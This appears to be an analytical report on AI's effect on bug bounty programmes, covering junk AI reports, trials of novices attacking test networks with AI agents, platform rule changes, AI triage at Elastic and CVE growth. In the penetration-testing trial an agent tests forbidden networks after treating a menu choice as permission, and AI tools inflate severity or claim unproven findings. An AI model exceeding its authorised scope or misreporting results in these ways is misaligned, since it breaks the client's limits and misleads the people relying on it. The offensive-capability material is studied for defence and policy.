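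The platforms' counts are consistent with this, since Intigriti has had a rise in both newcomers and their reports. Lee says the surge affected HackerOne's public programmes more than its private ones. That would be expected if many of the senders had no track record, since researchers usually need one to join a private programme.

A new account doesn't necessarily belong to a beginner. Lee says HackerOne uses its past data to tell a trusted researcher from "a newly created account backed solely by automated tooling", but an experienced programmer could be running those tools. Ross McKerchar, chief information security officer of Sophos, described three sources of poor reports to the Financial Times, in a story that also appeared in Ars Technica as *Bug bounty businesses bombarded with AI slop*. Some came from amateurs looking for bugs for the first time, and others from established researchers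 who were "sometimes getting led on" by their AI agents. The rest came from experienced AI builders whose systems scan software and submit reports automatically, and he said these were "creating absolute carnage".

The AI builders may be new to bug bounties and know little about security, but they know far more about running agents than an ordinary beginner. McKerchar didn't say how large each group was, so his account doesn't show how much of the junk comes from amateurs.

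### Valid reports and earnings

Jenkins says that about 15% of newcomers' reports to Intigriti are valid and that AI lets newcomers send five reports in the time two used to take. If so, the average newcomer would go from 0.3 valid reports to 0.75 in the same time. Newcomers would find two and a half times as much without becoming more accurate, and triagers would have to reject about four reports from each of them instead of two.

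Those valid reports could all be minor. GitHub, Lee and Skelton don't say how many serious findings come from people new to the work.

Evidence on earnings suggests that most of the money does not go to less experienced researchers. In *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, Sprague (2026) writes that researchers on HackerOne's bounty platform earned more than $47 million in the first half of the year, over 25% more than a year earlier. If that covers all of HackerOne's bounties, it is less than the $51 million estimated earlier from annual totals. Payouts had also already started to rise in late 2025. Sprague says the growth "isn't evenly shared", because easy findings pay less as automation increases competition for them. She runs a company that sells access to human experts, so she has an interest in this conclusion, and she gives no breakdown by experience.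 GitHub also says its top earners are those who "go deep".

Sophos's published figures show that few participants in its bug bounty programme get paid. About 420 researchers took part in 2025, and the company paid $59,400 for about 52 reports. Even if every payment went to a different person, about seven in eight participants earned nothing. For flaws in its Windows security product, Sophos paid $9,600, of which one researcher received $6,000. Most of this happened before the February 2026 models came out, so the figures show how hard it was for newcomers to get paid, but not how AI has affected their chances.

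Duplicates probably hurt beginners most. During the pandemic, only 7% of the valid reports from researchers who started in 2020 earned the reward for being first. A beginner who gives a popular model a simple instruction is likely to get the same results as other people. Torvalds gave bug hunters the same warning in a message quoted on DSHR's Blog (2026) and asked them to add something of their own, such as a patch.

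### Trials with and without AI

In an experiment, researchers decide who uses AI, so an influx of newcomers can't distort the result. Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, tested 24 novices and 24 experts on reverse engineering, which means figuring out what a program does without its source code. Each participant analysed one small program with AI and another without it. They could choose among models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are about two years old. Graders scored each written explanation from 0 to 8, and the researchers divided the score by the minutes spent.

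With AI, novices' understanding per minute rose by 98%, a statistically significant gain, and they were no longer measurably slower than the experts, whose rate hardly changed. The 98% figure may be too high. It corresponds to a rise from 0.04 to 0.07 points a minute, but elsewhere the paper appears to put the novices' unaided rate at 0.06, which would make the gain much smaller. Groups of 24 are also too small to establish that novices with AI equalled the experts. The results measure how well participants understood a program, which is only the first step towards finding a flaw in it.

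The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, commissioned a larger trial from the research organisation RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 157 people who attempted a set of security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of them, chosen at random, could use AI models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The challenges included carrying out three attacks from start to finish. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with a technical background. Very few participants completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

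Most of these effects were not statistically significant because the groups were small. If half the participants were novices, about 39 novices had AI and 39 didn't. The margin of error would then be roughly 20 points either way on the 18-point gain, and closer to 30 on the 13-point difference between novices and technical participants.

AI helped novices most with the opening questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning AI gave people enough basic skill or motivation to carry on. Refusals held some novices back. Half of the participants with AI had a model decline to answer, and 40% of those participants needed at least three follow-ups.

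The trial tested chatbots, and coding agents soon did much better. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, while the human participants had eight hours. The prompts contained no real security knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when a process got stuck.

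Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That seems likely, but the researchers ran the agent themselves and tested no novices. One model also used progress that another model had made on the same target, so at least one solution was easier than it should have been. The challenges were also contest puzzles, so each one had a solution to find.

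The most recent trial is also the closest to real work. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied penetration testing, in which a client authorises people to attack its systems and report what they find. They matched 40 people into 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly chose one member of each pair to have access to Claude Code running the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical test network. Experts checked the findings, and each finding earned 1 to 8 points depending on its severity.

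| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted findings per person, average | 5.6 | 15.3 |
| Accepted findings per person, median | 2 | 14 |
| High or critical findings per person | 4.1 | 9.4 |
| Median score | 13 | 56.5 |
| Highest score | 158 | 135 |
| People who found flaws on the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Share of claimed findings rejected | 19% | 25.5% |
| People who tested systems outside the permitted scope | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

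In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI had more findings and a higher score. This is strong evidence that AI helps people find serious weaknesses in a fixed time. The model cost only about $7.50 per person. However, the weaknesses were in a test network, and a "finding" could be a further result of an earlier break-in, so the trial doesn't show that the same people could find an unknown flaw in a well-maintained product.

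A bounty that rewarded only the first finder would not pay for all of this gain. The AI group had about 306 accepted findings, of which 104 were distinct, while the other group had 112, of which 62 were distinct. The AI group's total was therefore 173% higher, but its number of distinct findings was only 68% higher. Under such a bounty, 34% of the AI group's findings would have earned a reward, compared with 55% of the other group's. Of the 13 people with AI who found flaws on the internal network, 12 had got in through the same application.

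### Does AI narrow the gap or widen it?

AI might narrow the gap between beginners and experts by supplying knowledge that only beginners lack, which would help experts very little. Or it might widen the gap, because experts choose better targets, give the model more useful information and catch its mistakes. In that case, beginners would mainly produce more junk reports.

Whether AI narrows the gap between beginners and experts can depend on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or a difference. Suppose AI takes a beginner from one finding a month to four, and an expert from ten to twenty. The expert used to find ten times as much as the beginner and now finds five times as much, but the expert's lead has grown from nine findings a month to sixteen. Since bounties pay for each finding, the difference in their earnings would probably grow too.

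The trials by Basque and colleagues and by Aguirre and colleagues both suggest that AI narrows the gap between beginners and experts, though the second does so only weakly. The spread of scores in Yu and colleagues' penetration-testing trial also suggests this. That trial didn't separate beginners from experts, but matching should have given the groups with and without AI a similar mix of both. The best score was twelve times the median without AI and 2.4 times the median with it. AI therefore raised the median much more than the top score, although each top score comes from a single person.

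A contest run by Hack The Box, a security training company, is harder to interpret. In November 2025, 958 human-only teams and 120 teams with AI agents attempted its 36 puzzles. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times the human teams' overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%. Measured in percentage points, however, the AI teams' lead may have been larger among the top teams. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, gives the top teams' solve rates as 27% with AI and 16% without, a lead of 11 points. If human teams overall solved, say, 2% of the puzzles and AI teams solved 6.4%, the AI teams' overall lead would be only 4.4 points.

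The contest's speed results suggest that AI widens the gap between stronger and weaker teams. Elite AI teams were several times faster than elite human teams, while lower-ranked AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. However, teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI, and lower-ranked teams weren't necessarily less experienced.

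Skill with AI may matter as much as skill in security. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* describes a university contest in which 64% of the participants who knew little about security but had a lot of experience with AI earned middling or high scores. Of those with neither kind of experience, 85% solved at most one puzzle. The study had only 41 participants, and because all of them could use AI, it can't show how much AI helped. It also measured experience with AI by the number of security challenges someone had already solved with it, so the participants with a lot of AI experience had practised security too.

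Players with little knowledge often pasted the whole puzzle into the model repeatedly, hoping for a better answer. The researchers call this "answer shopping", and it succeeded about 13% of the time, half the usual rate for novices. One player with no security background did much better by asking the model to explain things and using its answers to set it new tasks. That player solved several puzzles and came second among the complete beginners.

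Skelton gives the best example from real bounties of AI widening a researcher's search. He says skilled researchers find one way around a permission check, then use AI to look for the same mistake across all of a customer's websites. Flaws of this type used to emerge from a programme over years, but can now surface within hours or days. A beginner could run the same search, but only after finding the first flaw. Skelton gives no figures for how common the practice is.

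The trials tend to show a narrowing gap between less and more experienced researchers, probably because the organisers removed some of the hardest parts of the job. They chose the target and made sure it had weaknesses, so participants didn't need an expert's sense of where to look. In a bug bounty, researchers have to decide for themselves which products are worth attacking and when to give up.

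People may also become less important to the search itself. When Yu and colleagues had the same agent attack their network alone, it produced 22 valid findings, more than the average person had with its help. In the university contest, the best agent would have placed second among the human teams, at a cost of about $95. A beginner might have done better by letting such an agent work alone than by repeatedly intervening.

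But the unattended agent never got into the internal network, though most of the people using AI did. It kept working on one application that led nowhere, while a participant whose agent had stalled on the same application redirected it to a different one and got in. In another case, the agent reported that it had run out of options, but it found a way in after the participant told it to keep looking. Someone else accepted a similar assessment and stopped. From now on, experience may mostly help people know when to overrule a model, though this evidence comes from a handful of people.

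### Why beginners struggle to judge a finding

A report can be accurate and still not describe a vulnerability. GitHub receives many well-written reports in which the attack starts with the victim downloading a malicious project. The reports are often right that the project could then run code on the victim's computer, but Git works that way by design, and GitHub considers users responsible for deciding which projects to trust. A beginner would not learn this from the code or from a successful demonstration. GitHub's published list of ineligible findings covers some of these cases, but a beginner has to know to read it.

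Severity is hard to judge because it depends on how people use the software and what access an attacker needs to begin with, which source code seldom shows. An expert can fill in some of this from experience, but a beginner has little except the model's rating to go by. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes 27 findings, of which 14 had mismatched severity ratings, 13 of them too high.

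False findings also waste time before anyone sends a report. In the reverse-engineering trial, three participants described a memory flaw that didn't exist after the AI suggested it. They spent more than three times as long as average on the parts of the program where it was supposed to be. Across the trial, people who used the AI's vulnerability-finding feature more tended to understand the program less. Basque and colleagues didn't test whether the feature caused this, and people who were already struggling may have been more likely to use it. Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but they still make some.

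Two participants in the penetration-testing trial show how much the accuracy of a report to a client depends on the person using the agent. Their agents found similar evidence of a possible flaw in a password-reset page. One participant reported it as an account takeover, although nobody had reset a password or logged in. The other told the agent to state that it hadn't completed the attack.

A working proof of concept is the best protection against false reports, and a beginner can ask an agent to build one, but it helps only if the beginner checks what it demonstrates. In the university contest, players typically ran the AI's suggested command and pasted back the result within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions. Even very experienced players did this. Sophos recently received a fabricated report so convincing that its engineers spent part of a weekend trying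 to reproduce it. If a company's own engineers need that long to recognize a false report, a beginner may not be able to do it at all.

Inexperience could also lead researchers to test systems that are off limits. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, the 20 people with AI made 505 attempts against systems they had no permission to test, compared with 8 for the other group. Four people made most of those attempts. In one case, an agent proposed testing a forbidden network, the participant picked that option from a list, and the agent treated the choice as permission. A beginner who did this in a real bounty programme would break its rules and might break the law.

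### Success stories and the people they leave out

The most direct evidence that a non-expert can find a serious flaw is an anecdote from the developer of an AI model. Anthropic reports that some of its engineers, who had no formal security training, asked Mythos Preview to find flaws that would let an attacker run code on another machine, and had a complete, working exploit by the next morning. If the account is right, the model can do the whole job without an expert's guidance. But the engineers worked at the company that built the model and could presumably ask security specialists there for help. The anecdote also doesn't show how often such requests fail.

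A newer player quoted by Macaulay and colleagues gave a more modest account of using AI to get past an unfamiliar obstacle in a 2026 puzzle contest. The player would probably have given up without it, and came away treating the AI's output as "a hypothesis to be checked". An outsider can also pass on a real mistake. The person who told OpenSSL's maintainers about a reversed check that Claude had noticed admitted to being no expert. These cases can't be used to calculate a success rate.

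A hypothetical example shows why the success rate matters. Suppose 5,000 beginners each spend a weekend and $50 on an agent, and one in 500 finds a serious vulnerability worth $5,000. Ten people earn $50,000 between them, and several publish accurate accounts of how they did it. The other 4,990 have nothing to write about, and the group has spent $250,000. If each unsuccessful beginner also sent in one bad report, triagers would have to read about 500 of them for every serious flaw.

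The platforms could replace at least the invented numbers about reporting with real ones. Lee says HackerOne already uses its records to identify promising new researchers. The same records could show what share of each year's newcomers had a high or critical report confirmed within twelve months, how many reports they sent before that, and what they earned. Comparing the newcomers of 2024 with those of 2026 would show whether more of them succeed, although some of the "newcomers" would be experienced people with new accounts.

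## How have programmes changed their rules, and what does that do to the figures?

During 2026, many programmes changed who may send a report, how many they may send and what proof they must include. Most did so to spend less time on worthless reports. The changes also affect the statistics, often in the same direction as a real improvement in bug hunting would, so it is now harder to tell from the records whether newcomers succeed more often.

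### Closures and pauses

Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript on many web servers, tightened its programme three times by early April. It received over 30 reports between 15 December and 15 January, according to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026), compared with the usual six or seven a month, according to Briefly's *Understanding Node.js' New Signal Requirement for Security Reports*. The project first required a minimum "signal", HackerOne's score for the quality of a researcher's past reports. On 19 February it shut out researchers who had no score yet and told them to contact the security team on Slack instead.

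Node.js then stopped paying for reports because it had lost its funding. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that the Internet Bug Bounty, a donation-funded scheme on HackerOne, had funded the rewards but had itself paused. In the statement quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, HackerOne said that AI was helping people find flaws faster than open-source projects could repair them, and did not blame junk reports.

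In mid-April 2026, Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, was still offering up to $10,000 for a critical flaw. On 21 April it announced that it had discontinued its paid bounty. A day later it changed the wording to "temporarily suspended" and cited the number of illegitimate AI-generated reports. It still accepts reports without paying for them, but researchers must reproduce the flaw themselves and include screenshots.

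In March, Google told researchers that its programme for open-source software would require better evidence for some reports, such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) describes this as a refusal to accept AI-generated reports, but the statement it quotes only raises the standard of proof. The higher standard evidently wasn't enough, because from 1 October the programme stopped accepting reports of flaws in the products themselves, and Google said that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid (Markovic, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026). Google promised an update in early 2027.

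According to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026), the programme still accepts reports about the supply chain, meaning the systems Google uses to build and distribute the code. Google asked researchers to take their other findings to its remaining programmes.

These closures, and curl's, are therefore poor evidence about the quality of AI-assisted reports. If HackerOne's explanation is right, the Internet Bug Bounty paused because it received too many valid findings.

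### Limits on reports and accounts

In June 2026 Apple limited how many new reports a researcher can have open at once, according to *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026). Apple hasn't disclosed the limit, but it told the Financial Times, in a statement reproduced by 9to5Mac, that researchers "can easily request an increase".

The cap became public because it stopped Bynario, a security startup with ties to the "bugonomics" paper. Bynario says it used ChatGPT to find more than 50 bugs in macOS in three weeks, including a way to gain unrestricted access to a Mac. MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026) reports that Bynario had sent Apple only five reports in 2026 when it reached the limit. Apple contacted Bynario after the newspaper's enquiries but hasn't confirmed how many of the bugs are vulnerabilities.

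Other caps apply mainly to people without a track record. The cryptocurrency platform Immunefi allows new researchers one report every 24 hours until one earns money, as Oyama and colleagues describe. On HackerOne, each programme can set its own minimum signal. According to HackerOne's *Signal Requirements*, researchers below the minimum get three trial reports in total across all the programmes whose minimum they don't meet. If they use all three without success, they must wait 90 days. A confirmed vulnerability restores all three reports, and a duplicate of a confirmed vulnerability usually restores one report.

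Identity checks make it harder to get around such limits with new accounts. Bugcrowd began requiring them in May 2026 for the bounties it manages, and also slowed submissions from accounts with poor results. Researchers must upload a government identity document and take a live selfie, according to Bugcrowd's *Verifying Your Identity*. HackerOne now requires verification too, but only for bounty programmes. Cyber Security News' *HackerOne Requires ID Verification for Bug Bounty Program Submissions* reports that anyone can still report to a public programme that pays nothing. Oyama and colleagues note that identity checks exclude researchers in some countries altogether.

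### Proof, deposits and lower pay

In May 2026, GitHub began requiring a working proof of concept that demonstrates real harm. It also stopped paying cash for findings that lead to a code or documentation fix but pose no significant risk, and now rewards them with branded merchandise.

Apple asks for a working exploit or a reliable proof of concept, and may ignore someone's reports for 180 days if they keep sending unvalidated AI findings. It makes an exception for anyone who captures a "Target Flag", a piece of data that Apple has placed where only a successful attack can reach it, much like the flag in a capture-the-flag contest. Target Flags exist for only some types of attack.

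Requiring a deposit makes it expensive to send junk reports in bulk. On Cantina, a platform for cryptocurrency projects, researchers stake money when they submit a report. Oyama and colleagues explain that Cantina keeps the deposit if the report is spam or low-effort AI output, but refunds it if an honest report turns out to be wrong. With a hypothetical $10 deposit, a thousand junk reports would cost the sender $10,000, while an honest researcher would only lose the use of the money for a while. The scheme's weakness is that someone has to decide which wrong reports were honest.

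GitHub also cut its public rewards by at least half at every severity level from 27 July, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). GitHub (2026) now pays members of the public $5,000 for a high-severity flaw and members of an invitation-only group $20,000. A researcher can qualify for that group with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low.

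If bug hunters at GitHub responded to pay as they did at Google in 2024, halving the rewards would reduce the number of distinct vulnerabilities by only about 13%. That estimate is based on the response to a pay rise, and people may react differently to a cut. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* reports that Google raised rewards for Android, lowered them for Chrome and now wants concrete proof, because AI has made it easy to explain a flaw once someone has a test that triggers it.

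### How Elastic uses AI to check reports

Besides changing their rules to reduce the number of reports, programmes can use automated triage to reduce the work of reading them. The most detailed public account comes from Elastic, a search and security software company that received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026. Its engineers spend 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report, so reading them all would take roughly 700 to 1,400 hours, about as much as one person could work in those six months.

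HackerOne's own AI removes some reports first. Anthropic's Claude then analyses the rest in eight stages:

1. It summarises what the researcher claims.
2. It assesses whether the behaviour is a security flaw or works as intended.
3. It works out who could realistically carry out the attack, and whether they would gain anything they don't already have.
4. It checks that Elastic still supports the product and version.
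5. It calculates a CVSS severity score.
6. It determines whether an automated test could reproduce the flaw.
7. It recommends reproducing the flaw, accepting the report without a test, rejecting it or requesting more information.
8. It rechecks its own analysis, for example for signs that it has simply adopted the researcher's description.

A separate AI review then scores the severity before it has access to the first analysis. If the two assessments differ fundamentally, the report goes straight to a person. Otherwise, the system may try to reproduce the flaw on a temporary computer that shuts down after 30 minutes. These tests confirm the finding about half the time.

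The whole process costs about $2 for a typical report, mostly for the use of Claude. That doesn't include the engineers' work building the system or the time of the person who still makes the final decision on every report. Other companies give AI more authority. HackerOne's agents close clear-cut reports automatically, according to Lee, and CoinLab's *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports* (2026) reports that HackenProof handles 70% of submissions without a human.

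Elastic tested its system on 764 old reports with known outcomes, and it agreed with the human engineers on 85% of them. The system's accuracy may differ from that figure because the engineers may have been wrong. If they had rejected a real vulnerability, as triagers apparently did with GitGuardian's leaked keys, the test would count the same mistake by the system as correct. Elastic also gives the system past acceptance rates for each type of flaw, which could carry past biases into new decisions. The 764 reports presumably came from the same history of about 3,300 that Elastic used to tune its rules, so the system may do worse on new reports. Elastic had not yet published the system's accuracy in live use.

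A high rate of agreement is also easy to reach when most reports are bad. Elastic gives more detail about an earlier test on 300 reports, in which agreement rose to 84% and precision to 68%. Precision here presumably means the share of reports accepted by the system that the engineers had accepted too. Elastic doesn't state how many good reports the system rejected, but one can estimate it by assuming that the system rejected 70% of the sample, as it does with reports in general:

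| | Engineers accepted | Engineers rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System accepted | 61 | 29 | 90 |
| System rejected | 19 | 191 | 210 |
| Total | 80 | 220 | 300 |

On these figures, the system would have rejected 19 of the 80 reports the engineers accepted, or about a quarter. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed rejection rate. At 60%, the system would have rejected about 11% of the good reports, and at 80%, about 41%. A system that rejected everything would have agreed with the engineers 73% of the time. Elastic has improved the system since, but an agreement rate of 85% alone doesn't rule out rejecting this many good reports.

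Wrongly rejecting a valid report can do far more harm than wrongly accepting an invalid one, which wastes up to an hour of an engineer's time. A wrong rejection leaves a vulnerability in the product, where an attacker may find it. The researcher loses the bounty and perhaps some reputation, and may stop reporting to that company or publish the flaw in frustration. Suppose automatic rejection saves $100 of an engineer's time per report, and the average wrongly rejected vulnerability eventually costs the company $20,000. One such mistake in every 200 rejections would then cancel the saving. Elastic's final human check reduces this risk, provided the engineers don't just approve what the system recommends.

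### When does it pay to discourage researchers?

Rules can also discourage researchers from writing good reports. Oyama and colleagues examine this in a mathematical model of the race between researchers and attackers. They treat proof requirements, deposits, caps and identity checks as a single burden on taking part, which they call friction. It affects researchers but not attackers, who can break into a company without joining a bounty programme.

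In the model, a vendor posts a reward for severe vulnerabilities. Expert researchers join as long as it is worth their while, and then they and a fixed number of attackers search for the same flaws. The harder someone searches compared with the others, the likelier they are to be first. An expert's expected gain is:

gain = chance that a severe flaw remains × chance of finding it first × (bounty + value to reputation) − cost of effort

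Experts keep joining until this gain falls to the level of the friction. If a platform increases the friction, some experts leave. Those who stay search harder because, with fewer rivals, each hour of work is more likely to earn a bounty.

In the base case, with ten attackers, friction rises from 0.1285 to 0.1750 in the model's own units, and the number of experts falls from 25.81 to 8.79 (the model allows fractions of a person). Each remaining expert puts in about 17% more effort, but the experts' total effort still falls by 60%, from 9.25 to 3.68.

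Readers can work out the vendor's costs from the published figures. In the table, "triage burden" is the cost of handling the reports that one unit of search effort produces.

| Vendor's cost | Low friction | High friction |
|---|---|---|
| Damage by attackers | 8.65 | 12.21 |
| Bounties | 4.45 | 2.07 |
| Total if triage is free | 13.10 | 14.28 |
| Triage at a burden of 0.20 | 1.85 | 0.74 |
| Total at a burden of 0.20 | 14.95 | 15.01 |

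When triage is free, friction costs the vendor 1.177. The vendor saves on bounties, but attackers do more damage because fewer researchers find the bugs first. At a triage burden of 0.20, the saving on triage nearly offsets this, and the vendor loses only 0.062. The vendor breaks even at a burden of about 0.211, which is the 1.177 loss divided by the 5.57 units of effort that friction removes, and above that friction saves it money.

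The threshold is higher for vendors with more to lose. Friction becomes worthwhile at a burden of 0.118 when the damage from an exploited flaw is a third of the base value, and at 0.849 when the damage is more than three times the base value. A bank should therefore be slower than a small games company to add friction for researchers, even if both receive the same amount of junk.

These numbers illustrate how the trade-off works but don't measure it. Oyama and colleagues chose the two friction values so that about two-thirds of the experts would leave, so the model doesn't predict that an identity check or a cap would drive away that many. They also make several assumptions that affect the result:

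- The vendor doesn't change its bounty when the platform changes the rules. A vendor that kept adjusting its bounty would never gain from friction in the base case, since it could reduce the number of researchers more cheaply by paying less.
- The number of reports rises in proportion to search effort, and every report costs the same to check.
- Researchers and attackers look for the same flaws. Oyama and colleagues cite a RAND study in which fewer than 1% of flaws had a second finder within 90 days, but about 40% did over fourteen years.
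- Attackers win most of the races. With more plausible odds, the threshold falls to between 0.03 and 0.20, so friction would already pay at a burden of 0.20.

The model's most important omission is the drop in worthless reports that platforms introduced the rules to achieve. It counts only experts' reports on severe flaws, so a rule that removed a thousand worthless reports and deterred two experts might look harmful in the model and still be worthwhile. However, if attackers and researchers increasingly use the same AI models, they will probably find the same flaws sooner, and losing a researcher will matter more than the RAND figures suggest.

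Oyama and colleagues also offer a test that a vendor can apply to its own records. The vendor multiplies the number of severe reports lost under a rule by the damage that one exploited flaw would do. If the rule saved more than that, it has certainly helped. Suppose a vendor saves $200,000 a year on triage and bounties and receives four fewer valid reports of severe flaws. The rule has certainly helped if an exploited flaw would cost less than $50,000. If it would cost more, the test is inconclusive, because attackers may never find those four flaws.

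### What the rules do to the statistics

A platform that tracked results per researcher could easily overlook the harm. In the model's base case, each remaining expert's chance of being first to find a flaw rises from 1.69% to 2.30%. The platform would see its members doing 36% better, even though as a group they were protecting the vendor less well.

Totals and the share of reports that are valid can mislead too. In the invented example below, a programme would normally receive 60 reports from newcomers, 15% of them valid, and 40 from established researchers, 40% of them valid. Each rule is applied separately, and people have found the same 25 vulnerabilities in every row.

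| Rule | Reports received | Valid reports | Valid share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| Cap holds back 20 reports from established researchers | 80 | 17 | 21% |
| Proof requirement deters 50 invalid reports and 5 valid ones | 45 | 20 | 44% |
| Closing one part of the programme sends away 38 invalid reports and 2 valid ones | 60 | 23 | 38% |
| Limit on newcomers removes 40 of their reports | 60 | 19 | 32% |

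When a programme caps reports, the number it receives can't show how many bugs researchers have found. If Bynario's count is right, Apple received five reports that year from a company that had more than 50 bugs to describe. A limit on *open* reports also makes the number received depend on how quickly the programme closes them. Someone allowed five open reports can send about 60 a year if Apple takes a month to close each one, and about 120 if it takes two weeks. Submissions could therefore double because Apple's staff had become faster.

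Proof requirements raise the share of reports that are valid, even if nobody gets better at finding flaws. This makes the share hard to use as a measure of AI's accuracy, because GitHub, Apple and Google all either tightened their standards of proof in the same year that the models improved or had strict ones in force. GitHub also decided to reward some minor findings with merchandise instead of money, so the number of paid reports can fall while the number of useful ones stays the same.

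After a closure, reports may move somewhere else. Reports to Google's open-source programme will fall steeply in the last quarter of 2026, and reports to its other programmes may rise as researchers follow its advice. Adding up the reports to all of Google's programmes would correct for most of this shift, but no public total will include what new researchers report to Node.js over Slack. HackerOne's identity check may push people who don't want to show a passport towards programmes that pay nothing. When a programme such as Nextcloud's stops paying but keeps accepting reports, payouts fall without any change in what researchers find.

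Limits on newcomers make it much harder to learn whether AI helps beginners. If 15% of a newcomer's reports are valid, as at Intigriti, there is a 61% chance that none of the first three will be valid (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). Most such newcomers would use up their trial reports on HackerOne and have to wait 90 days, though a duplicate of a confirmed flaw could give some of them another attempt. Until they succeeded, they could send only about twelve reports a year to programmes whose standard they didn't meet. An AI tool that let them write five reports in the time of two would barely change that number. Those who got past the limit would also be unusually good or lucky, so the data would make newcomers look more skilled than they are.

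Identity checks also change how many researchers a platform counts. If a person with five accounts goes down to one, the count falls by four and the average output per researcher rises, even though the same person is doing the same work.

Most of these effects reduce the number of reports. HackerOne's record volume in the third quarter of 2026 is therefore more impressive than it looks, since it came after the platform and its customers had made it harder to submit reports.

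Google's total payouts may be informative for a similar reason, since lower rewards should reduce them. SecurityWeek reports that Google expects to pay more in total in 2026 than the $17.1 million it paid in 2025, even though individual rewards may fall. If the average payment falls and the total still rises, Google must have paid for more findings. But the higher Android rewards could also raise the total, so Google would need to publish the number of paid vulnerabilities in each programme to show whether findings had increased.

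## Do records outside bounties show the same jump?

The public CVE catalogue, Microsoft's patches and mail to the Linux security team also show a jump in 2026, larger than the estimated growth in HackerOne's valid reports. Bounty platforms don't control these records, so a cap on submissions or an identity check affects them much less than it affects bounty counts. They aren't fully independent of bounties, since many flaws that bug hunters report get a CVE. Counts of flaws that attackers are known to use have mostly grown much less.

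### CVE totals and the forecast

The research group Epoch AI compiles the catalogue's monthly figures. The totals below come from Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026):

| | 2024 | 2025 | January to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All CVEs | 39,718 | 47,801 | 106,057 |
| High or critical | 17,567 | 19,605 | 53,500 |
| Share high or critical | 44% | 41% | 50% |

The total was 2.5 times as high as in the same eleven months of 2025, and the number of high or critical entries had tripled. Other counts differ slightly. According to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), the security vendor VulnCheck's count for the year passed 100,000 on 13 November, while the tracking site CVE.ICU's count was 97,664 the next morning.

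The severity ratings are less certain than the totals. Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) states that the share rated critical has roughly halved, but in Epoch AI's data it rose from 8% in 2025 to 11% in 2026. The two may rely on different scores. Epoch AI uses the rating from whoever issued the CVE, and uses a third party's only if the issuer gave none.

Few people expected this many CVEs. In February, FIRST (2026), an international association of security response teams, predicted that the year's total would pass 50,000 for the first time. Its median forecast was 59,427, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). FIRST raised its forecast to about 66,000 at mid-year, and the catalogue passed that in September. Another 11,617 entries in December, fewer than November's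 17,223, would put the year's total above the original interval.

CVE publications were almost exactly on FIRST's forecast until May. The catalogue gained 20,264 entries in the first four months, compared with about 19,800 for one third of FIRST's median full-year forecast of 59,427. In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026), the vulnerability researcher Jerry Gamblin calculated that publications were already 46% above forecast by the end of April, but he used a model that predicted only 43,757 for the year.

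### Who issues CVEs, and for what

Even the growth in those four months came mostly from record-keeping. GitHub, which issues CVEs for open-source projects, published 4,313 between January and April, up from 785 a year earlier. Gamblin attributes this to a larger team and a campaign to give CVEs to flaws that GitHub had already listed under its own numbering. VulnCheck, which issues CVEs for flaws that nobody else has claimed, went from 26 to 837. Their combined increase was 4,339, about the same as the whole catalogue's net growth over those months (4,323 in Epoch AI's data). Declines at some other issuers offset increases at others, such as Mozilla and Chrome.

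Changes of this kind have distorted the catalogue before. Epoch AI notes that the Linux project gained the right to issue its own CVEs in February 2024 and then assigned thousands to routine fixes, which raised the totals for 2024 and 2025. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* also fitted a statistical model to monthly counts since 2017 and found that growth had sped up in October 2022, before the current tools existed.

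New apps and code libraries also bring new flaws, so the catalogue would grow even if nobody became better at finding them. But the world's code can't have grown enough between April and November to triple the monthly total, and many of the flaws are in old code.

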